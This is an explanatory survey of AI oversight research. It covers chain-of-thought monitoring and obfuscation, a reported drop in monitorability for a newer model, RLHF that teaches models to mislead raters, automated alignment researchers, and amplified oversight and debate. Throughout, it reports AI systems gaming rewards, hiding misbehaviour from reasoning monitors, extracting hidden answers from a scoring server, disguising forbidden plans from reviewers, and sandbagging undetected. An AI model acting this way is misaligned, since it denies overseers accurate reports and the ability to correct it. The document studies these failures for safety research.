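The main argument for not training a model's reasoning comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a March 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and eight colleagues. Korbak and colleagues cite it among several studies in which researchers prompted a less capable language model to act as the monitor. In these studies, models that exploited flaws in their reward functions often revealed this in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A monitor that reads the reasoning could therefore catch more misbehaviour than one that sees only the model's actions.

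The monitor can be weaker than the model it checks, which is the important point for scalable oversight. Reading an open statement of intent is easier than judging a debate about logic, but this helps only as long as models make such statements.

If a developer penalises a model during training whenever the monitor flags its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer misbehaving or by no longer mentioning the misbehaviour. If the misbehaviour still earns a reward, training favours the second. In an invented example, a model cheats on 10 of 100 tasks, and its reasoning reveals the cheating on 9 of them. After training with the penalty, it cheats on 8 tasks, and its reasoning reveals the cheating on 1. A developer who looked only at the monitor's alarms would see them fall from 9 to 1 and conclude that training had almost solved the problem, although the model still cheats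 on 8 tasks.

Korbak and colleagues conclude from Baker's work that shaping the reasoning directly might make it a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions. They also warn that if developers use a monitor to find and fix weaknesses in their training tasks over many training runs, they may end up selecting models whose misbehaviour the monitor does not detect, even though no single run penalises the reasoning.

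Training also shaped the reasoning in OpenAI's 2024 method, but the answer key provided an independent check. A developer who rewards innocent-looking reasoning, however, usually has no trusted label for whether the model's intentions were innocent.

### The joint position paper of July 2025

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* turned this argument into a recommendation that staff at all four organisations supported. Of its 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, 6 at OpenAI, 6 at the UK AI Security Institute and 5 at Anthropic. Others worked at Meta, Amazon, Scale AI, Magic, and the research organisations Apollo Research, METR and Redwood Research. Five of the six OpenAI authors had also co-written the March paper, including Jakub Pachocki, who became the company's chief scientist after Sutskever left. Sutskever and Schulman, by then at Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, endorsed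 the position paper. It represents its authors' personal views, so it does not commit their employers to a policy.

Several signatories, including Geoffrey Irving, Buck Shlegeris and Julian Michael, had worked on debate or amplification. The paper explicitly recommends monitoring as an addition to existing safety research, not a replacement for it, so their support didn't mean they had given up on debate or amplification.

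Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why it may be possible to monitor a model's reasoning. The first is that hard tasks require the model to write its reasoning out. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information passes through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a piece of text. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only through the text the model has written. A long enough series of steps that depend on one another therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. Models learn from human writing to use this memory much as people use language, so by default people can understand it.

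This does not guarantee that a monitor will detect misbehavior. A model could use words in ways that people cannot decode, or write out harmless reasoning while the incriminating part happens in its activations. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning. According to the position paper, it is likely but unproven that many of the most severe harms require enough planning for it to appear in the text.

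The second reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when a task doesn't require it. This helps, but it is a weaker reason than the first because training or a change of circumstances could remove the tendency. For example, a penalty on long reasoning might lead a model to skip steps that a monitor needs. Korbak and colleagues could not say how much of existing monitors' success depended on this tendency rather than on tasks that require written reasoning.

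They identify several ways in which developers could lose this source of evidence:

- More reinforcement learning on outcomes could move the reasoning away from readable English, since people no longer write or evaluate most of the data.
- Rewards for short, polite or valid-looking reasoning could make it less faithful.
- Training the final answer could affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same network weights produce both.
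- New architectures could let models carry out long reasoning internally, without writing it down.

The third risk makes a policy of not grading the reasoning harder to apply. Training the answer to look good can change how the model reasons, even when the grader sees only the answer. Showing the reasoning to users may also create legal or reputational pressure to make it look safe. Korbak and colleagues therefore made no recommendation on whether developers should publish the reasoning.

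The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, report the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models) and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might release an earlier version of the model. But the paper accepts that a developer might reasonably supervise a model's reasoning if doing so greatly improved the model's alignment and reduced monitorability only slightly.

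### What OpenAI measured

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both published ways to measure chain-of-thought monitorability. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model score a chain of thought on legibility, meaning whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning whether the text includes the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer. The method is easy to apply because any generally capable model can do the scoring, but it doesn't directly test whether a monitor catches misbehaviour.

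OpenAI tested monitors more directly in late 2025. It found that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not meaningfully reduce monitorability overall. The second finding was encouraging because the policy of training only on outcomes depends on reasoning staying monitorable through training. But on certain tasks that models could manage with less reasoning, the chain of thought became shorter during training and monitorability fell. This matches Korbak and colleagues' distinction between reasoning that models need to write out and reasoning they write out from habit, and more capable models will need to write out their reasoning on fewer tasks.

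The study also found that a developer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar ability with reasoning that is easier to monitor. This takes more computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The legibility tax of 2024 was a loss of accuracy instead. Asking the model follow-up questions and monitoring its reasoning about those too improved the results further.

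OpenAI later released test data and code so that other developers could report comparable results. It also added results to the system cards of four earlier models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 thinking, the sort of reporting the position paper had asked for. But outsiders cannot reproduce the full set of tests because some rely on private or restricted data.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported another reassuring result in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. It examined controllability, which is how well a model can change the form or content of its reasoning on request. A model that cannot do this when asked is less likely to be able to tailor its reasoning to a monitor. The publication lists monitoring as one layer of OpenAI's safety approach, alongside safety training, behavioural tests and code review by AI agents. OpenAI had therefore kept a descendant of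 its critic models, the AI code reviewers, while adopting chain-of-thought monitoring.

### Accidental grading

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded a limited amount of chain-of-thought reasoning while training some released models. It had therefore not fully followed its policy, stated in the announcement as "we avoid penalizing misaligned reasoning during RL" and reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*. OpenAI corrected the reward process and found no clear evidence that the grading had reduced monitorability.

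Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that these graders are language models that read a record of the model's work and produce scores that affect its reward. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its review is useful outside scrutiny, though Redwood acknowledges that discussions with its own and OpenAI's staff substantially informed it.

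OpenAI described the grading as accidental, which implies that graders are not supposed to score the reasoning. This rule is stricter than one against penalising misaligned thoughts, because it also rules out rewarding tidy or confident reasoning. The incident suggests that a small amount of such grading need not cause obvious damage, but it shows much less about the effects of sustained or deliberate training on the reasoning. The tests may also have been too coarse to detect some effects, so "no clear evidence" of harm does not rule them out.

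### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's results for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, were less encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September 2026, reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The system card describes the change as a "substantial decrease" and reports significantly lower monitorability for most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also found that Astra sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when testers instructed it to.

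Controllability rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra, according to the trade publication Forkast. Six months earlier, OpenAI had described low controllability as reassuring, so by the company's own reasoning the increase is a reason for concern.

Why monitorability fell is less clear. Forkast attributes the drop to recurrent depth, an architecture that lets a model repeat internal computation without writing out each step. That would match the position paper's warning about new architectures and mean that a developer could lose readable reasoning without ever grading it. But Forkast is a secondary source, and OpenAI's safety overview does not mention the architecture. More reinforcement learning or greater general ability could also have contributed.

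OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. Less misbehaviour could also explain some of the missing incriminating statements, since there would be less to reveal. Conversely, if the system that raised the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop in flags might reflect reasoning that reveals less. The two results are therefore hard to interpret separately.

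OpenAI monitors all internal use of Astra, including the chain of thought, and has extended misalignment monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools, which it says takes significant computing power. It still describes preserving monitorability as "a core goal of the research program", but now says the results show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Gizmodo contrasted the decline in monitorability with a 2025 position paper signed by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers. The decline does not contradict that paper, which described monitorability as fragile, but OpenAI deployed Astra widely, so low monitorability was not enough to stop a release.

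Some researchers are now studying the alternative that OpenAI has avoided, which is to train models to reason in ways that are easier to monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* (October 2026) compares three methods on openly available models with between 4 and 24 billion parameters. One has the model imitate selected examples from a teacher, another uses reinforcement learning with a larger model as judge, and a third trains only the text of the chain of thought. Three other models act as monitors on twelve tasks before and after training. Using different models as monitors reduces the chance that an apparent gain comes only from learning what one judge rewards. But a model might still learn to produce reasoning that satisfies all three monitors and omits what matters in a situation the tests do not cover, which is the problem that led OpenAI to leave the reasoning alone.

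## Anthropic moves from debate to automated alignment research

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described process-oriented learning, in which a developer rewards a model for working in ways that people understand and find effective, even if a practice attempt fails. Experts could follow each step because the model would have to justify it to them. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising way to train safe and transparent systems up to and somewhat beyond human ability. This part of Anthropic's agenda comes closest to legibility training. It is almost the opposite of OpenAI's policy of leaving a model's reasoning alone, and it is open to the objection that OpenAI researchers later raised against training that reasoning.

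Anthropic placed more hope in scalable oversight for systems that exceed human abilities. It argued that ordinary human feedback might fail because people might not know enough to give accurate feedback, a model might fool them into rewarding misleading advice, or accurate feedback might take more effort than people could supply at the scale training needs. Anthropic concluded that AI systems would have to partly supervise themselves or help people supervise them. It was studying methods including debate between AI systems and extensions of Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback guided by written principles.

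Anthropic also used debate to argue for building large models, saying that the method could not work on small ones. Debate was one of several methods, and Anthropic described its plans in general as short-term bets that it would change as it learned more. If the methods worked, Anthropic expected to have models that appeared aligned even on very hard tests, but it would still need to find out whether they were only pretending. It hoped to do so through interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

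### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

In 2023 there was little direct evidence for the second of Anthropic's three worries, that a model might fool the people rating it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided some. The researchers worked at Tsinghua University, the University of California, Berkeley, Anthropic, New York University and George Washington University. Two of the Anthropic researchers, Akbir Khan and Samuel Bowman, had worked on the debate experiments.

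The researchers used two tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved of with what was correct. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to check the answer against the passage. In the second, a model wrote a program for a problem from APPS, a collection of coding challenges. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check the program and could run it on their own tests.

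For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained models against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments in Khan's debate study, and the other from users' comparisons of chatbots' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for code. In a pilot, the students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

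| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

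After training, people approved of the models' answers more often, but the answers were barely more correct. In the first row, raters were wrong more than half the time. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they weren't trying less hard.

The trained models cited invented statistics that sounded authoritative, and their arguments for wrong answers were consistent, whereas the original models had contradicted themselves. Their incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading the code and relied on tests. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

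Kirchner and colleagues had found that training for correct answers makes solutions harder to follow. Wen and colleagues show that training for approval can do the same without improving accuracy. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and misled raters far less often, so the flaws in the reward seem to be responsible. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the raters had little time and no AI help. The study is therefore good evidence that training for the approval of unaided raters can mislead them, but it doesn't test whether a critic or a debate would have helped. Wen and colleagues noted that most studies of such assistance had not used subtle, misleading errors like these, with Saunders and colleagues' study of planted flaws as an exception.

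### The January 2025 list and the record on debate

Anthropic's next public statement on scalable oversight, *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (January 2025), centred on this problem. It compares a capable model to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher. The student may learn to write answers that earn high marks while knowing they are wrong.

In the list's notation, R is the reward a developer can give, such as human approval, and R* is the reward for correct answers. Random differences between the two do limited harm. The worst case is a model that understands the differences well enough to exploit them. Anthropic suggested experiments in which researchers start from a known R*, add errors to produce R, tell the model about some of the errors, and train it on R with or without a method such as debate. The researchers can then measure the result against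 R*.

One possible remedy on the list is recursive oversight, in which a developer uses assistants trained on R to construct a better reward, R′, then repeats this to get R″ and so on. Anthropic's examples were splitting up tasks, as in amplification, and setting AI systems against each other. It grouped debate with prover-verifier games in the second category, citing OpenAI's legibility experiment by Kirchner and colleagues. It hoped that in both, the only stable outcome of the game would be for the model to perform as well as it can.

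Anthropic wrote that it would be excited to see more such work, but that the list did not describe its own projects and that it lacked the capacity to invest in many of the directions. The list shows that members of its Alignment Science team still thought debate worth pursuing in 2025, but not whether anyone at the company was pursuing it.

Anthropic's publications since then don't settle the question. Khan and colleagues' 2024 debate study had Anthropic co-authors, and the index of Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, which runs to July 2026, lists no later paper on debate. But the index also omits Khan's study and the 2024 study of RLHF, so it could be missing later debate papers too. On the blog, Anthropic has given much more prominence to other subjects, above all to auditing models for hidden misbehaviour and to automated research. Nothing there suggests that Anthropic tried debate and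 rejected it.

### Using a model's own consistency

Developers could also try to avoid depending on human judgement at all. The January list included the idea that honest answers might share a recognisable structure, which would let a developer identify what a model believes without knowing the right answer. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Unsupervised Elicitation*, which introduced an algorithm for drawing out a pretrained model's skills without supervision. Such methods use the consistency of the model's own judgements in place of human labels.

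In a simple consistency check, a developer asks a model which of two answers is better, then asks again with the order reversed. If the model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first, it should still give A 80% when A comes second. The developer can train the model to make such judgements agree without anyone having to say whether A is better.

This approach makes neither the output easier to check nor the checker stronger. Its weakness is that consistent judgements can still be false. If a model reversed every verdict, its judgements would agree with each other just as well. A method from Anthropic's later work on automated research had the same problem. It searches a model's internal activations for a pattern that separates good answers from bad ones, but the search does not show which side is which. The method decides which side is good by choosing the option that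 agrees more often with a weaker model's labels, so it still relies on some outside judgement. Anthropic's March 2026 follow-up, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, stress-tested these techniques on datasets meant to reflect the difficulties they would face in practice.

### Automated researchers on a problem with a score

Jan Leike had promised in 2023, while at OpenAI, to build an automated alignment researcher, and others at Anthropic also expected to need one. *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay by one of the company's safety research leads, predicted that any adequate safeguards for broadly superhuman models would probably exist because AI had sped up safety research.

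In April 2026 Leike and Kirchner were among the researchers who reported an experiment with such a system. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training examples for a stronger one, standing in for people who supervise systems more capable than themselves. The aim is for the strong model to learn the task better than its teacher knows it. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

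(strong model's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% if it learned from correct labels. A student that scores 70% has recovered half of the gap, or 0.5.

Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, where it could propose ideas, write code and train models. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a remote server, which held the correct answers and returned only a score. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, because agents without one soon converged on similar ideas.

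For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the main task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Their best result recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The four existing methods included a form of unsupervised elicitation and a critic, in which the strong model learned to write critiques to help its weak teacher. The strong model had only 4 billion parameters, so these results are limited evidence of how well either method would work at larger scale.

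That score probably overstates the agents' performance, because they could submit as many predictions as they liked, and the researchers acknowledge that the test set had in effect become part of the search. When the researchers applied the best method to new tasks, it still recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another method did well on mathematics but worsened results on code. When they tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

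The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the company detected and disqualified such entries, but that none of the researchers had predicted them.

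The experiment also bears on the assumption in OpenAI's 2022 plan that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. This comparison is their own impression, and they had a score to guide them. Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research could move from finding ideas to evaluating them.

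### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026 Anthropic gave automated researchers the more practical job of training small open models to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and power seeking (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). Anthropic had published a related system, A3, in March. The August study is more informative about checking because it describes in detail the measures meant to keep the results trustworthy.

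For each failure, four agents surveyed the published literature. Five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose a method, describe it in a short paper, submit its code to an AI monitor for approval, and train the target model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the model and shared the result with the other agents. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test data.

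On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. They also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

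Anthropic reported that the agents improved the target model on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. On every failure, the top-scoring method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In nearly all cases, they also reduced misbehaviour in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving. These tests make it less likely that the agents had only fitted their methods to the benchmarks.

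Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results. The automated score is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck is more likely to have inflated it. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They propose that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

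The size of the advantage also depends on which human result is used for comparison. On deception, the automated researchers closed an average of 85% of the gap, while the six people who worked on it closed an average of 20%. Anthropic puts the advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. This setup is closer to the situation Anthropic expects, in which a model helps to align its successor. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But the evidence is weaker than in the main experiments, because the same kind of audit was both the target and the test, and it covered only the ten chosen failures.

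### Checking the automated researchers

Both experiments relied on a score that people trusted in advance, which scalable oversight usually lacks. In April the score came from correct answers that the agents could not see, and in August it came from benchmarks that people had already built. Chen and colleagues chose their task partly for this reason, and contrast it with problems where success is hard to measure, such as scalable oversight itself. The blog version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

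*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains what could go wrong without a score. Geoffrey Irving, who had co-written the original debate proposal, wrote it with Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl and Jacob Pfau. They worry about research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. They set aside cases where the AI researcher sabotages the work, or where it finds no solution and people know it. They argue that important parts of alignment research have no clear test of success, and that people supervise many of those parts poorly. A developer could then deploy a misaligned model, sincerely believing that the research had shown it to be safe.

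Anthropic suggests that if the agents discovered weak-to-strong methods that worked across many fields, developers could use those methods to train the agents to judge research that has no score. But someone would first have to show that the methods still work on such research, and good results on tasks with known answers wouldn't be enough to show that.

For now, other copies of Claude do much of the checking. The August agents submitted 1,601 methods, far too many for people to check by rerunning them. One monitor read each program for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared it with the agent's written description. After the runs, another monitor read the agents' full records, including their chains of thought, and confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%, none of which became a reported result. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score.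 In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

This is amplified oversight in practice, though without a debate. The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor was the same model as the researchers, so they could share blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag*, a 2025 paper on Anthropic's blog, supports that warning. It found that models could deliberately underperform on machine-learning research without simple AI monitors noticing.

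In the August study, Chen and colleagues also tried to make the research itself legible. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, its data and its reasons for trying the method before it saw any results. It could not change the text afterwards, which prevented it from inventing a rationale for a lucky result. The second monitor rejected papers that misdescribed the code or left out a detail needed to repeat the work. These are documentation rules, however, and nobody trained the agents to write papers that a weaker reader could verify. Chen and colleagues also did not measure whether people who read the papers could tell sound methods from flawed ones.

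The methods were mostly familiar, which must have made them easier to check. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. But the methods grew more complex during each run. Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for outcomes will eventually produce ideas that people cannot easily verify, which they call "alien science". They suggest legibility training to prevent this.

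That suggestion is the clearest sign of interest in legibility training in Anthropic's published research, but neither 2026 study reports carrying it out. For the kind of research Anthropic has automated so far, a benchmark could replace the answer key that OpenAI's version needed. Research without a benchmark would need another way to tell a sound explanation from one that is merely persuasive.

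## Google DeepMind makes amplified oversight its stated plan

While Anthropic's published work turned towards automated research, Google DeepMind kept amplified oversight at the centre of its plans. In August 2024 its AGI safety team, roughly 30 to 50 people, summarised its recent work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people.) The team named amplified oversight as one of its three "big bets" of the previous year and a half, along with testing models for dangerous capabilities and studying what happens inside neural networks. According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, the team adopted the term because "scalable oversight" can also mean checking a very large number of outputs.

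The team's work on amplified oversight focused mostly on debate. Kenton and colleagues had just found that debates gave weaker judges little or no help on tasks where no text was hidden from them. The team suspected that the judges were the problem, because the debaters' arguments seemed quite good. It was therefore training language models to judge more like people do, and planned to train the debaters next. The team also warned that even perfect amplified oversight might not be enough, because a model could behave badly in situations unlike those in its training.

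In April 2025 Shah and colleagues made amplified oversight part of a broader plan for addressing severe harm from AGI. They call the plan a research agenda and expect it to change. Its first step for misalignment, which they define as an AI system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend, is to obtain good oversight.

### The definition

Shah and colleagues define amplified oversight by an ideal in which a person can give feedback on an AI system's output as good as if they "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced that output" and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision.

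The reasons matter because of how the plan defines misalignment. If overseers knew everything the system knew when it acted, and were always right to endorse what it did, the system could not knowingly do harm without their knowledge. Nobody expects to achieve this for everything a model might do, so amplified oversight aims for it one output at a time.

This is a higher standard than catching visible mistakes. One of the paper's examples is a move by AlphaGo, the company's Go program. A person may not know whether an unusual move is good, even when it contains no error to point out. To judge it, the person would need the program's information about where the move leads. Amplified oversight is meant to draw out that information by having another copy of the system argue about the move.

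This approach may not reveal some of what a model knows. A model may act on a statistical pattern in a huge dataset that has no short description in words. Shah and colleagues say amplified oversight should take such reasons into account but do not explain how. People can also be biased on questions they understand, for example by preferring longer answers, and the plan suggests modelling these biases and correcting for them if they prove to be a problem. The ideal overseer is also imaginary, so no experiment can directly compare real feedback with it.

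### The assumptions behind the plan

The plan emphasizes AI assistance because Shah and colleagues assume that nothing fundamental stops AI systems from exceeding human ability. The further AI systems exceed it, the less able people are to supervise them, especially at the speed and scale at which machines work, so oversight has to use AI as well. The plan mainly covers systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

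Google DeepMind is very uncertain when such systems will arrive but finds 2030 plausible. It therefore prefers methods that a developer could add to its existing training at short notice over research that might offer stronger guarantees but might not be ready in time. Critiques and debates qualify because both can supply a reward for the kind of reinforcement learning that developers already use.

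Shah and colleagues also think that AI systems could speed up AI research, which would leave people less time to respond to problems. They accept that AI may then have to take over more safety work, but they treat automation as a way to accelerate alignment research and not as its main aim, which they contrast with OpenAI's 2022 plan. The difference may shrink if progress speeds up. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, an interview published by the podcast host Daniel Filan in July 2025, Albanie, who co-wrote the plan, described it as a diversified portfolio that would concentrate on automated safety research if development accelerated sharply.

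### From good labels to a trained model

Albanie summarised the plan for training an aligned model in three steps: get very good labels, use them to train the model, and make sure the good behaviour generalises. Amplified oversight covers only the first step. He expected its labels to be extremely expensive, which affects the other two steps.

The second step, guiding model behaviour, aims to get as much information as possible from each label. A rater's comparison of two answers gives the model at most about one bit of information, however long the rater spent thinking. A written critique can provide much more. Feedback on each stage of a long task can too, because the model learns which stage went wrong.

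In the third step, robust training, the developer chooses where oversight is needed. A model might behave well in every situation the developer checked but badly in a rare one, so the plan recommends searching for inputs likely to cause failures and training on those. This search can miss some failures, because a deceptive model might misbehave only when it sees the factors of an enormous number, which the developer could not calculate and so could not put in a test.

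Shah and colleagues would cover far more inputs by using AI judges that are cheaper to run, reliably estimate their own uncertainty, and refer uncertain cases to a stronger source of oversight. They would also use similar judges to monitor the model after release, in case training has failed. The judges could be misaligned too and might deliberately overlook bad behaviour. If a judge overlooked it only half the time, the penalties from the other half would probably still train the behaviour away. The judge would therefore have to overlook it reliably, which would give developers a good chance of catching the judge with planted examples of bad behaviour.

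### Why debate comes first

The plan lists critiques, debate, and methods that split a problem into parts (such as Christiano and colleagues' amplification), but not legibility training.

Google DeepMind planned to focus most on debate because researchers can study it mathematically before superhuman systems exist and can test parts of it with current models. The plan compares debate with weak-to-strong generalisation, the problem that Anthropic later gave its automated researchers. Shah and colleagues were more hopeful about improving human labels than about understanding generalisation from flawed labels well enough to rely on it.

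Their preference rested more on theory than on experimental results. They report that the self-play training by Arnesen and colleagues raised judges' accuracy by only about 4%. In another project from 2024, language models debated code in front of people with no programming experience, and the results were mostly negative even after training with RLHF. The review includes no results from the judge training that Google DeepMind had described eight months earlier.

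According to the plan, these experiments are also hard to design. Ordinary RLHF already handles simple tasks, so debate adds nothing there, and models cannot debate tasks that are too hard well enough to learn. Researchers also have to imitate the gap between people and superhuman AI. Hiding a text from the judge imitates only a gap in information, and a small model used as the judge may be too weak to follow the debate.

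### Combining human and AI raters

The plan's other way to improve oversight is to use the different strengths of people and AI raters. *Human-AI Complementarity*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in October 2025, is the team's most detailed test of this. Raters checked the facts in 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's language model. Skilled raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, so the researchers could score the other raters against those labels.

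Their AI rater searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the rater's confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict. For example, if 31 of 50 usable runs agreed, its confidence was 62%.

The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually, and their majority votes were right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the majority votes were right on 71.3%. The researchers therefore kept the AI's verdict when it was confident and used the human vote when it was not, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

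The improvement is about 30 more correct labels, all from the 15% of sentences that went to people. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. The method also needs an AI rater whose confidence reflects its accuracy, which is harder on some tasks.

The researchers then tested whether the AI could also help people with the sentences it found hard. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's work, and the table compares the main versions of this help with unassisted raters on the 280 sentences.

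| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear effect |
| Verdict only | More accurate | Slightly less accurate, not significant |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
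| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence. Those shown quotations, reasoning and a verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, the highest rate for any version of the assistance, but they also repeated its mistakes. Search results with quotations were the only help that significantly improved overall accuracy on these sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters given this help were more accurate when the AI was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3% unassisted) and no less accurate when it was wrong.

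This result fits poorly with the definition of amplified oversight, under which people should understand the AI's reasons. In this experiment, showing raters the AI's reasoning along with its verdict misled them when the AI was wrong. They did better with evidence they could check themselves. Providing such evidence is closer to legibility than to critique, because it leaves the judgement to the rater.

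The debate version did not cause over-reliance, but it did not help raters either. They saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not, with no rebuttals. The researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, and raters had twice as much text to read as in the next longest version, so they may have ignored it. The result is weak evidence against debate in general, but it suggests that showing people two opposing arguments will not be enough to help them judge factual accuracy, which Shah and colleagues had proposed as a practical use of debate.

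In a further experiment, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations. Using these raters' majority votes for the hard sentences raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%. However, people who had taken part before could join this experiment, and the researchers think practice may account for some of the improvement.

A later round supports that explanation. Individual raters working without assistance were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. Dividing the work between people and the AI still helped, but the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences. Showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall. Developers may therefore have to keep testing their assistants as both the raters and the AI improve.

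### What the plan wants from outputs

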